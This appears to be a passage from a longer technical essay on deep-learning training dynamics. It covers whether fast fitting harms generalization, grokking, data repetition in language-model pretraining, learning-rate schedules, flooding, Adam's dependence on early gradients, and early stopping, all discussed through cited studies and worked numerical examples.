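The training loss can fall fast for two reasons. The examples may share a structure that is easy to learn, so that learning from some of them improves the predictions for all of them. Or there may be so few examples that the network can easily memorize each one. The loss curves can look alike, but the network predicts new data well only in the first case.

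Gning and Dohmatob's model, in which fast noise inputs compete with a slow core feature, can produce both. Suppose there are 360 noise inputs and the core's contribution θ starts at 0.01. Their formula gives the time at which θ reaches 0.83:

| Strength ε of the core feature | Training examples | Training loss | θ reaches 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400 | stays near 10% of its starting value for a long time | at t ≈ 3,100 |
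| 0.1 | 400 | almost zero by t ≈ 300 | by t ≈ 300 |
| 0.01 | 330 | almost zero by t ≈ 300 | never |
| 0.01 | 720 | stays near 50% of its starting value for a long time | at t ≈ 620 |

Strengthening the core feature and removing 70 examples both make the loss collapse at about the same time, but with opposite results. When the core feature is stronger, the loss falls fast because the model is learning the rule, so the speed is a result of good structure. When only 330 examples remain, the noise weights fit every label, and this fast fit stops the core from growing.

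### Does faster training generalize better?

Premise 4 seems to contradict a well-known result. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) proved that a model trained with SGD for only a few steps has a small generalization error, which is the gap between its loss on the training data and its loss on new data.

The proof compares two runs that make the same random choices on datasets that differ in one of their N examples. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, as in linear models) and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example cannot move the two runs farther apart. A step on the differing example can, but by no more than 2αM, where α is the learning rate and M is an upper limit on the size of the gradient. SGD picks that example only once in N steps on average. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) states the resulting bound:

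gap ≤ (2M²/N) Σα,

where the sum runs over all steps. With M = 1 and 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.004 for 50,000 examples and at most 0.4 for 500.

The bound limits how much any single training example can influence the network, but not how much the starting weights can. On average, an untrained network performs equally badly on training data and new data, so there is no gap between the two, even though its random starting weights entirely determine its function. Training for a small number of steps therefore guarantees a small gap, but the network may still perform badly.

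The same bound explains why a fast fit is often a good sign. Suppose a dataset has two classes and random labels. No model can have an average cross-entropy below ln 2, or 0.69, on new data, so a training loss near zero means a gap of about 0.69 between training loss and loss on new data. With M = 1, the learning rates must then add up to at least 0.35N, which is about 17,000 for 50,000 examples but only about 170 for 500. If a linear model fits 50,000 examples well before the sum reaches 17,000, their labels are very unlikely to be random. An equally fast fit on 500 examples is much weaker evidence of structure.

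Later work used training speed to predict test performance. *Speedy Performance Estimation for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) ranks network architectures by the sum of their early training losses, and this ranking matched their test performance better than other cheap estimates did. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) explains the connection for linear models. It starts from the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the whole dataset before learning from any of it. By the chain rule of probability,

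ln p(all data) = Σ ln p(example i | examples 1 to i − 1).

Each term is the negative of the loss on an example the model has not learned from yet. If these losses fall quickly, the early examples have helped the model predict the later ones, which is a form of generalization. After the first pass through the data, the model has seen every example, so a low loss may only reflect memorization.

Even the Bayesian version of the link does not always hold. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) shows that the marginal likelihood can favour a model that generalizes poorly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) adds that a model can take more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood if it predicted the first example better.

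None of this contradicts premise 4. Architectures that learn the same dataset at different speeds also differ in how well they suit it, so their speed can predict test performance without causing it. To test premise 4, researchers would have to change the speed of fitting while keeping the data, the network and the accumulated regularization the same.

Comparing learning rules at equal training time can also give a different result from comparing them at equal training loss. *Untrainable elements determine what physical learning remembers* (2026) compared three learning rules for electrical circuits with diodes. After equal training time, the fastest rule seemed to generalize better than a slower one. At equal training loss, the fastest rule had the higher test error in 29 of 36 paired runs. The rules differ in more than speed, so this does not isolate the effect of speed either.

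### Separating the rule from the memorized part

*Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports a case in which extra data made the training set faster to fit. The researchers trained small transformers on the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which compares two strings of DNA letters by filling in a table of scores. Each input was a pair of five-letter strings, and the answer was a table of 36 numbers. Around the dataset size at which the networks began to generalize, they needed fewer steps to reach 98 percent training accuracy when given more examples. The researchers suggest that a partly learned rule explains many examples at once and leaves less to memorize.

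To check this, they added four random bits to each answer and kept them fixed throughout training. No rule predicts these bits, so the network has to memorize them. With few examples, training accuracy on the tables and on the bits rose at about the same pace, while accuracy on new tables stayed low. With more examples, the network fitted the 36 numbers before the four bits. Early on, the gap between training accuracy on the tables and on the bits roughly equalled the accuracy on new tables. Adding random bits is therefore a practical way to find out why a training loss is falling.

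In networks that memorize first, how fast a network fits its training data can be a poor predictor of whether or when it generalizes. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a two-layer network on 20 percent of the addition table modulo 97, with five random seeds. All five runs first reached 99 percent training accuracy at the same recorded step, 2,000. Four generalized between 20,000 and 210,000 steps later, and the fifth did not generalize within 400,000 steps. The recorded times are coarse and could hide small differences in speed, but such differences are unlikely to explain a tenfold range in the delay.

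### Dataset size and network size

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) define the critical data size as the fewest examples with which a network both fits its training data and reaches its usual accuracy on new data. They trained a one-layer transformer on different fractions of the addition table modulo 113. The network fitted every training set, whatever its size, within about 400 steps. With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, its test accuracy never reached 50 percent. Around the critical size, it generalized after about 3,500 steps, and with much more data, it generalized after about 500.

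The speed of the fit hardly changed, so it cannot explain these differences. Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits explains them better. Above the critical dataset size, memorizing the data takes larger weights than learning the rule, so weight decay favours the rule.

The threshold was less sharp on text. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small transformer to classify IMDB film reviews, with starting weights ten times the normal size and weak weight decay. Its test accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and reached about 87 percent after roughly 350,000 steps. On Yelp reviews, cutting the training data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5 percent.

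It is unclear whether larger networks need more data. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, 2024) found that on modular addition, a transformer with a hidden size of 64 generalized almost perfectly from 3,000 examples, while one with a hidden size of 32 needed 4,000. Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more data on IMDB. The two studies used different tasks and starting scales, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

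When a network is too small to memorize its data, the remaining loss can push it toward the rule. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer with a hidden size of 8 on 3,000 addition examples. It first memorized some of them without improving on new ones. In some runs, training and test accuracy then rose together, along with the size of the weights. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss that memorizing could not remove, which also makes the core grow in Gning and Dohmatob's model. The experiment is consistent with premise 2, but it varied the size of the network, not the timing.

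A small dataset can also speed up learning in a useful way. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on a parity task in which the label depends on six of 20 input bits. Full-batch gradient descent learned the task in 1,500 steps from 16,384 examples, but took more than 2,000 steps with all 1,048,576 possible examples. Each step on the small set also takes less computation, so the total computation fell about a hundredfold.

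They attribute the speedup to chance imbalances in a small sample, which make the output layer grow early. A larger output layer then speeds up learning in the first layer. A small dataset with random labels gave a comparable speedup, and changing the layers' starting scales or learning rates removed much of the small dataset's advantage. For some tasks they began with a small subset and then moved to larger ones, which gives the network new errors to learn from after it has fitted the first examples. So a fast early fit on little data need not trap a network near its random start. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes training very large networks on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets, with very high learning rates.

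### Examples that follow from others

The composition of a dataset can matter more than its size. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on two kinds of artificial facts. Atomic facts link two entities directly, such as a person and her employer. Inferred facts follow from two atomic ones, such as the link between that person and the city where her employer is based. They then tested whether the models could complete inferred facts that were left out of the training data.

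With 7.2 inferred facts per atomic fact, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but by then its test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2 percent. Test accuracy took about 50 times as many steps to become almost perfect. With 18 inferred facts per atomic fact, the network reached 96.7 percent test accuracy before it finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues kept the ratio at 9 and changed the number of entities, the gap between fitting and generalizing stayed about the same.

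The ratio of inferred to atomic facts matters because it determines how much more storage memorizing takes than learning the rule. With A atomic facts and φ inferred facts for each, a network that memorizes everything has to store (1 + φ)A facts. A network that learns the rule, combining facts in two steps, stores at most 2A, because it keeps one copy of the atomic facts in its lower layers and another in its upper layers. At φ = 3.6, memorizing takes 2.3 times as much storage as the rule, and at φ = 18 it takes 9.5 times as much. Enlarging the dataset at a fixed φ does not change how the two compare. But in modular addition, every extra example increases the storage that memorizing needs relative to the rule, which explains why dataset size alone mattered in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

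Higher ratios also made the networks fit their training data more slowly, although all of them finished within 25,000 steps. So the networks that fit more slowly generalized faster, as premise 4 predicts. But the ratio also changed which solution needed less storage, and stronger weight decay made the networks generalize sooner, so the experiment is consistent with the timing argument but doesn't test it.

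Data augmentation can raise the ratio. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) uses it to add inferred facts to real-world data, and puts the threshold ratio for slow generalization at about 3.6 in transformers similar to GPT-2. This threshold depends on the architecture.

### Random labels, wrong labels and duplicates

Some examples follow no rule, so a network can only memorize them. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 3,000 addition examples and 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers. To generalize on addition, a network had to be about 1,570 times as large as one trained on addition alone. The number of random examples made little difference.

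They suggest that the random answers force the network to keep its memorizing circuit, and that only a very large network has enough capacity left to learn the rule as well. When they gave the two tasks separate weights, a smaller network was enough. These results support an explanation based on capacity, but they provide little evidence about timing because the speed of fitting was not varied.

A wrong label that stays the same throughout training has a different effect from fresh label noise. In the two-weight network with output abx, suppose that the right answer is 1 but the label is always 1.5. Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at about (2.12, 0.71), where the output is wrong by 0.5 and the imbalance between the weights is still 4. Fresh errors of the same size would slowly remove the imbalance. Once a network has memorized a fixed wrong label, that label produces no more noise. Fixed labels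 keep producing noise only if the network cannot fit them all, as with Blanc and colleagues' copies of an example with conflicting labels.

Duplicates let a network lower its training loss without learning anything new. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the harm to language models with 34 to 344 million weights. In each run, 90 percent of the training tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10 percent from a smaller pool of documents that appeared R times each. The amount of computation was the same for every R.

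The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. The worst case for the largest model was about 155 repeats of a pool of 4.5 million tokens, and for the smallest it was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens. Across the models, repetition raised the loss on new text by at most 4.2 percent, but making up even this small difference takes a lot of computation. In its worst case, the largest model did only as well as one trained without duplicates on 67 percent as much computation.

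The peak may occur because a model can memorize a tiny pool using little of its capacity but cannot memorize a large pool that it sees only a few times. Chudnovsky and colleagues found a similar peak in a linear regression whose solution they could write down directly. That model has no training process, so timing is not needed to explain why duplicates do harm.

### Repeated passes in language-model training

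Developers have traditionally trained language models on most of their text only once, but high-quality text is becoming scarce. According to earlier work that Chudnovsky and colleagues summarize, training on the same text up to about four times is almost as good as training on new text. With more repetition, the training loss keeps falling, but the loss on held-out text eventually rises.

The turning point varies from study to study:

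- Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained transformers on 10 to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, the held-out loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes. Larger models reached this point sooner.
- In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the held-out loss reached its minimum at pass 16 and rose for the rest of a 100-pass run.
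- *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used only 7.4 million tokens of Korean text, and the minimum came after about five passes. By pass 32, the loss of a model with 336 million weights had risen from 4.89 to 7.61, which means that its typical probability for the right token was about 15 times lower. Randomly replacing some tokens during training reduced the rise from 2.7 to 2.0.

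Stronger regularization makes repeated text more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens and tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the weight decay together. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for both was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, and at that setting the larger model did better. Kim and colleagues estimate that very large models tuned this way would reach a held-out loss of 3.43, versus 3.75 for the best model with the usual weight decay. Reaching 3.43 with the usual recipe would take about 2.3 times as much text.

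Das and colleagues' sum λΣηₖ, which measures accumulated weight decay, makes the size of the change clearer. The largest model trained for eight passes, or about 6,100 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a cosine schedule. Over this run, a weight decay of 0.1 gives a sum of about 0.3, and decay alone would leave 74 percent of a starting weight. A weight decay of 3.2 gives a sum of about 9.8, which would leave less than 0.01 percent. In Das and colleagues' image networks, initialization memory had almost vanished at sums of this size. Kim and colleagues did not measure initialization memory, so we can't tell whether erasing it contributed to their improvement.

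With the stronger weight decay, both the training loss and the held-out loss fell much more slowly at first but ended lower, as premise 4 predicts. But weight decay also simplifies the network directly, so the slow start may be only a side effect of the stronger regularization. Kim and colleagues also found that weight decay did not help when they continued training an existing language model on mathematical text, possibly because the starting weights of such a model contain useful knowledge rather than random noise.

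A weight decay 30 times the usual strength is not always necessary. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a billion tokens. At the best batch size, 64 sequences of text, a weight decay of 0.3 was the best choice for any number of passes. Min also varied how the text was arranged in each pass. The table gives the lowest held-out loss and the pass at which it occurred:

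| Arrangement of the text | Batch size 64 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sequences in the same order | 3.011 (pass 16) | 3.205 (pass 8) |
| Same sequences, shuffled | 2.977 (pass 20) | 3.124 (pass 8) |
| Documents cut into new sequences | 2.971 (pass 24) | 3.064 (pass 24) |

New sequences make it harder to memorize exact passages, and their advantage was largest at the larger batch size, where SGD itself adds less noise. Adding weight decay to the embeddings (the weights that represent individual tokens) and sharing them between input and output lowered the best loss to 2.946, at pass 32. Min's experiments show that repeated text stays useful for longer with more variation and regularization, but they do not test the speed of fitting separately.

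Longer training does not always make the random start less important. Yang and colleagues analysed a model with an untrained random layer and trainable output weights that start at zero. With as many weights as examples and no label noise, the expected error on new data eventually grows as the square root of the training time. All of this growth comes from differences between models with different random layers, so averaging the predictions of several models reduces it. The analysis does not cover weight decay or feature learning, both of which can weaken the random start's influence. In the researchers' language-model experiments, averaging four models gave a loss 0.16 lower than one model twice as wide, for the same amount of computation.

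### When memorizing a small set helps

Fine-tuning continues training an existing language model on a smaller, specialized dataset, which can often be repeated many more times. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models could be trained on their fine-tuning data up to 64 times before they began to overfit.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that repeating data can even work better than using new data. They fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Every run had 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 solutions gave an average accuracy of 17 percent on difficult mathematics and science questions, while 32 passes over 1,600 solutions gave 39 percent. The improvement levelled off when the model could predict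 every token of its training solutions, even though its loss on held-out solutions was still rising.

Part of the gain came from the model finishing more of its answers, since an unfinished answer earns no credit. It completed only 24 percent of them within the length limit after a single pass, compared with about 89 percent after 32 passes. In a separate experiment with 16 passes, the model did better on the science questions after training only on solutions with wrong final answers (29.3 percent) than after training on correct ones (23.4 percent). Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems and were therefore more instructive. They leave open what causes the repetition advantage.

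These results are compatible with premise 4 because fine-tuning starts from a trained network. A fast fit that preserves most of that network would preserve useful abilities instead of a random function. Kopiczko and colleagues found no more forgetting after many passes over a small set than after one pass over a large one. This is consistent with the explanation, but they did not test it. Repetition helped only up to a certain number of passes, which depended on the model. The smaller Qwen3-4B did best after eight passes, with 29 percent accuracy, and fell to 12 percent after 128.

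## Learning rates, batch sizes and stopping

Lowering the learning rate slows fitting, but it also reduces accumulated regularization as Das and colleagues measure it, so it is not the obvious remedy it would be if fast fitting itself did the harm. Their sum for the noise in SGD, Σηₖ²/b, grows with the square of the learning rate ηₖ and shrinks as the batch size b increases.

### Adding up a schedule

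Suppose training lasts 10,000 steps at a batch size of 128. The middle column below measures accumulated SGD noise, and the right column, multiplied by λ, measures accumulated weight decay:

| Learning rate | Σηₖ²/b | Σηₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 | 0.0078 | 100 |
| Constant 0.1 | 0.78 | 1,000 |
| Cosine decay from 0.1 to zero | 0.29 | 500 |
| 0.1, then 0.01 after 5,000 steps | 0.39 | 550 |
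| 0.1, then 0.01 after 1,000 steps | 0.085 | 190 |

Over the same number of steps, a learning rate ten times higher produces a hundred times as much noise but only ten times as much weight decay. Cosine decay produces 3/8 of the noise and half of the weight decay that a constant rate would, and 92 percent of that noise comes in the first half of the run. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 1,000 steps of a 10,000-step run removes almost nine tenths of the total noise. Matching the effect of the other 9,000 steps at 0.1 would take 900,000 steps at 0.01 for the noise and 90,000 for the weight decay.

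With λ = 0.005, the accumulated weight decay is 5 at a constant learning rate of 0.1 and 0.95 with the early cut. Das and colleagues' image networks kept most of their initialization memory when the accumulated decay was about 0.5 and almost none when it was about 2.4, after we correct their sums for the cosine schedule. By that measure, the constant rate gives enough decay to remove almost all of this memory, but the early cut may not.

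Doubling the batch size halves the noise sum over the same number of steps. If the learning rate doubles too, both sums stay the same over a fixed number of epochs, because training takes half as many steps and each contributes twice as much. This only counts the noise that a schedule allows. The actual noise also depends on the training loss, which the learning rate can keep from falling.

### A fit that large steps cannot hold

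The two-weight network, with output abx and loss (ab − 1)², shows how the learning rate can rule out some solutions. Near an exact fit, each step multiplies the misfit, ab − 1, by 1 − 2η(a² + b²), where η is the learning rate. With small steps, a run from (a, b) = (2, 0) ends at the unbalanced fit (2.06, 0.49). At a rate of 0.3, the multiplier there would be −1.7, so any small misfit would grow and change sign at every step.

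A run from (2, 0) at this higher rate therefore overshoots. Its output goes from 0 to 2.4, then to −0.5, and then settles toward 1. The large misfits reduce the imbalance between the weights from 4 to about 0.1, and the run ends near (1.03, 0.97), close to the smallest solution. It removes 99 percent of the misfit within seven steps, compared with about 50 steps at a rate of 0.01. Contrary to premise 4, the faster fit is simpler here, because the higher rate changes the path as well as the speed.

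At some learning rates, the loss never settles. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved this for SGD in a model with a single weight θ, whose output is θ²x. If x and the correct output are both 1, each step changes θ by ηθ(1 − θ²), where η is the learning rate. At a rate of 1.1, θ ends up alternating between 0.81 and 1.12, and the loss (a quarter of the squared error) alternates between 0.028 and 0.015. The loss falls to zero only after the rate drops below 1.

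In a larger network, the loss can hover like this while the noise keeps changing other weights. Engineers had long seen the loss stay flat, then drop suddenly when they cut the learning rate. Three papers from 2019 to 2023 propose explanations for why a longer flat stretch often gives a better network.

### What changes while the loss is flat

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, studied the order in which a network learns different patterns. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network with the lower rate did better on both training and validation images until epoch 60, when they cut both rates. The network that started with the higher rate then overtook it.

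To explain this, they marked some of the images with a small patch that revealed the label. About 20 percent of the images showed only an object, 16 percent showed only a patch, and 64 percent showed both. At the lower rate, the network memorized the patches almost immediately. The images with patches then had little loss left, so the network learned to recognize objects mainly from the 20 percent without patches. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 70 percent, compared with about 83 percent after training on unmodified data. At the higher rate, the network ignored the patches until the rate was cut, and could learn to recognize objects from all 84 percent of the images that showed one.

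This resembles gradient starvation, where one easy feature lowers the loss before the network has learned another. The experiment does not show that the low-rate network kept more of its random start. It suggests that noise matters more than slowness or the learning rate itself. When Li and colleagues added noise inside the low-rate network, then reduced the noise at epoch 30, that network also learned the patches later. On ordinary CIFAR-10, such noise raised the low-rate network's validation accuracy by 4.7 points. Their theorem for two-layer networks also assumes noise whose strength stays fixed as the loss falls.

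Andriushchenko and colleagues instead measured the share of distinct neurons that were active for each image. In a late layer of a DenseNet, a deep image network, this share was typically 50 to 60 percent after training with small steps and 10 to 20 percent after training with large ones. Without momentum, weight decay or data augmentation, test error on CIFAR-100 was 60 percent with small steps and 35 percent with large ones. With small steps, the early and middle layers of a ResNet stayed very close to their random starting weights, so this result is relevant to initialization memory. Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the sparser features caused the lower error. They also found that still larger steps could keep a small network from fitting all its training points.

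*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for noise to remove neurons. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, then for common activation functions their gradient is zero on every example, so SGD leaves them at zero. Likewise, two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical. Near either state, the noise shrinks in proportion to the distance from that state, so each step in effect multiplies the distance by a random factor.

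Random multiplication can shrink a weight even when its average grows. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, but a typical pair of steps multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 steps, a typical weight has shrunk to about 0.5 percent of its starting size. Noise can therefore pull a neuron toward zero even where the average gradient pushes it away.

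Chen and colleagues calculated that while a two-layer linear network has learned little of a pattern of strength s, what it has learned grows at a typical rate of 2s − ηζ², where η is the learning rate and ζ² is the strength of the noise. Take ζ² = 4 and a weak pattern with s = 0.1, which may be just an accident of the training sample. At a learning rate of 0.1, the growth rate is −0.2, and 500 steps shrink the pattern's contribution by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. After the learning rate is cut to 0.01, the growth rate is +0.16, but each step covers a tenth of the time, so the pattern needs 6,250 steps to recover. A pattern with s = 1 grows at both learning rates. Staying longer at the high learning rate therefore delays the weak patterns further while the strong ones remain.

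Chen and colleagues then trained two image networks at a learning rate of 0.1 and cut it to 0.01 at different times. Training loss and test accuracy had both levelled off by step 10,000, but cutting the rate after that still gave higher final accuracy and fewer independent neurons. Changing the batch size had more complicated effects on the number of independent neurons, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/b) does not predict this measure of simplicity well.

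Keeping the learning rate high for longer raises both the loss integral and the sum of squared rates. The experiments on natural images therefore cannot show whether the high loss helped or only accompanied the larger steps.

### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments narrow the case for high learning rates. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) tested lower learning rates for the early layers of image networks. In 21 comparisons over ten epochs, changes in test accuracy correlated almost perfectly with changes in training loss (−0.996). The lower rates thus affected how far training progressed, with no sign of a separate simplifying effect. Over 100 epochs, the remaining effect followed the gap between training and test accuracy instead. That result rests on only three comparisons, but it suggests that short runs may not show how a schedule regularizes a network.

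A higher learning rate does not always improve the balance between layers either. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the layers of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 were most balanced at a rate of 0.01, and less balanced at higher and lower rates. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), too high a rate prevented a transformer from reliably learning to draw analogies, and made even combining known facts hard to learn. At lower rates, the network fitted its training data first and generalized afterward. On such tasks, fitting the training data quickly does less damage than taking steps too large for the network to stay at a precise solution.

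The timing of weight decay can matter as well as the total amount. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) trained language models with 162 and 405 million weights. Applying weight decay of 0.3 in only the first tenth of training lowered the larger model's final loss by about 0.025 in each of three runs, which makes the typical probability of the right token 2.5 percent higher. Weight decay over the first three quarters of training raised the larger model's final loss, and weight decay throughout raised it for both models, so more accumulated regularization was not always better. Early decay helped in every other setting the paper lists except one with AdamW. The experiments did not measure how much the trained models depend on their starting weights, so they do not show whether early decay helps by erasing that dependence.

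### A floor under the training loss

Flooding intervenes on the loss more directly. Training proceeds as usual while the loss J is above a chosen floor B, but when J falls below B, the weights move up the slope instead of down. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* does this by replacing J with

|J − B| + B,

which takes one extra line of code. The loss then fluctuates around B for the rest of training. In practice, the program makes the comparison separately for each mini-batch.

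In the two-weight network, flooding keeps simplification going. A step up the slope reduces the imbalance by the same fraction as a step down, 4η²L, because the reduction depends only on the square of the step. A floor of B therefore has the same effect on the imbalance as fresh label noise with variance B. With a floor of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance shrinks by 0.002 percent per step and takes about 230,000 steps to fall by 99 percent, but the output stays wrong by about 0.22.

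A similar effect occurs in general networks. A step down followed by a step up does not return to the same place, because the slope has changed in between. To leading order, the two steps together move the weights by

−(η²/2) ∇‖∇L‖²,

which lowers the squared size of the gradient. *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022) derived this connection and confirmed in an experiment that flooding reduces the gradient's size. The effect is of order η², like the drift from label noise, so it is weak at small learning rates.

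The original paper chose the floor by validation accuracy, and zero was one of the options. These are some of its test accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | With flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Two artificial classes, 10% wrong labels | 78.44% | 83.59% |
| The same, with early stopping | 81.09% | 83.87% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) | 92.27% | 93.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.38% | 75.31% |
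| CIFAR-10 with crops, flips and rate cuts | 88.05% | 89.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.00% | 45.83% |
| CIFAR-100 with crops, flips and rate cuts | 63.38% | 63.70% |

Flooding helped most on artificial data with wrong labels, and the best floor for the loss was higher when more of the labels were wrong. A floor discourages a network from becoming confident in wrong labels, which could explain these gains even if flooding does not reduce the influence of the random starting weights. On the image tasks, the gains were small or absent. The paper did not vary the starting weights to check whether their influence fell, so its results support keeping the loss above zero in some tasks but leave premise 3 untested.

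Later work criticized using a single floor for the average loss. An average of 0.05 over ten examples could mean ten losses of 0.05, or nine of zero and one of 0.5. Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, proposed a gradual version of flooding that pulls each example's loss toward the floor and limits the influence of outliers. Its accuracy was competitive with flooding's, and it produced smaller weights and a smaller gap between training and test loss. They also note that there is no theory for how to set the floor.

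*AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) gives each example its own floor. It trains helper networks on part of the data and sets the floors using their loss on examples they have not seen. An easy picture of a cat gets a floor near zero, while a mislabelled one gets a high floor. In the paper's experiments, this generally did better than a common floor. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) adapts flooding to datasets in which some classes are rare. Both methods aim to control more selectively what a network fits, not to keep SGD noisy long enough to remove the influence of its starting point.

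### Adam's memory of early gradients

Adam complicates the choice of schedule because its step sizes depend on past gradients. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. With the common decay rate of 0.999, each new step reduces the contribution of earlier gradients to this average by 0.1 percent.

Gronich and Vardi asked which solution Adam approaches very late in classification, when the learning rate is proportional to (1 + t)^α and t counts time in steps. A constant rate has α = 0. For a network with D layers, they distinguish these regimes:

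| Regime | Condition | With three layers | Late preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | α < 1/D − 1 | α < −0.67 | Largest margin relative to the biggest single weight |
| Intermediate | from 1/D − 1 to 1/D − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | The same, under an extra condition on the gradients |
| Fast | α > 1/D − 1/2 | α > −0.17 | Depends on the course of training |

The regimes are named for how far the schedule lets the weights move. A constant rate is in the fast regime for any network with more than two layers, while a rate proportional to 1/√t is in the intermediate regime for any network with two or more layers.

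A rough calculation shows why early gradients can determine the outcome in the fast regime. The loss there eventually halves about every 1,400 steps, whatever the schedule, and the margin grows in proportion to t. In a three-layer network the margin scales as the cube of the weights, so the weights grow as t^(1/3) and their speed falls as t^(−2/3). At a constant learning rate, this speed is proportional to the current gradient divided by √v. New squared gradients therefore change the relative sizes of v's entries by amounts that fall as t^(−4/3). These changes have a finite sum, so the relative sizes converge to values that depend on the earlier gradients.

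Suppose the early gradients of one weight were ten times as large as those of another, and this difference is still present when the proportions settle. From then on, the same gradient moves the first weight a tenth as far as the second. Adam still tends toward a large margin relative to the size of the weights, but the earlier gradients determine how that size is measured. This is why the final direction depends on the starting weights in Gronich and Vardi's narrow linear networks.

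This does not necessarily contradict Das and colleagues' finding that the starting weights have little lasting effect under Adam. They varied the overall scale of those weights, and Adam's division cancels much of the effect of scale but can preserve differences between individual weights. They also measured accuracy, which can be equal in networks whose weights point in different directions. Their runs were limited and used mini-batches, whereas the theorem concerns the eventual direction under full-batch training, in continuous time and without weight decay.

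The theorem also leaves out a small constant that Adam implementations add to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam behaves like plain gradient descent. So a strongly decaying schedule is not a proven remedy for initialization memory in practice, and it would slow training severely. With three layers, a learning rate at the edge of the slow regime falls to a ten-thousandth of its starting value after a million steps.

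### Raising the rate again

A schedule that suits one dataset can cause problems when the data change. Networks often do worse on a new task after training on an earlier one than they would from a random start. Lyle and colleagues suggest that both this and the delay in grokking occur because the network's later steps are too small to replace its existing features, which in this case it learned on the earlier task.

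Their remedy depends on the effective learning rate, which is η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent and η/‖θ‖ for Adam. Larger weights reduce the effect of each step, as in the BatchNorm networks. If the weights grow during training, the effective learning rate therefore falls even when η is constant.

Lyle and colleagues add normalization layers and rescale the weights to their initial norm after each step, so that the learning rate schedule controls the effective learning rate. They then raise the rate at regular intervals, or when a statistical test detects a change in the loss. This improved generalization when they continued training an image classifier on a growing dataset, and in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. High rates help a network discard old features, but the increase has to be temporary because the network needs low rates to make the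 fine adjustments for a good fit.

### When to stop

Early stopping is nearly the opposite of the advice to train longer so that a network can simplify. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) describes the usual procedure, in which the engineer tracks the loss on held-out validation data, stops training when it no longer improves, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation loss. According to the textbook, this gives a simpler model because the network has less time to fit noise.

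Early stopping favours simple functions if the network starts simple and adds complexity as it trains. In the cubic example, training from zero leads straight to the parabola, and stopping early gives an even flatter curve. If the curve starts with a large wiggle, only long training with weight decay removes it. Early stopping keeps a network near its starting point, so it favours simple functions only when that starting point contributes little to the output.

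Noisy labels and repeated text are good reasons to stop early, because with further training the network mainly memorizes. But it is hard to tell when the loss has reached its minimum. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* simulated stopping rules on 174 language-model runs, with an evaluation every 250 or 300 steps. Stopping after one evaluation without improvement missed the lowest loss in 79 runs, by up to 0.65. Waiting for three such evaluations missed it in 10 runs, and waiting for five missed it in 2, by at most 0.01. Most of those 79 runs used random token replacement, which made the loss fall more slowly.

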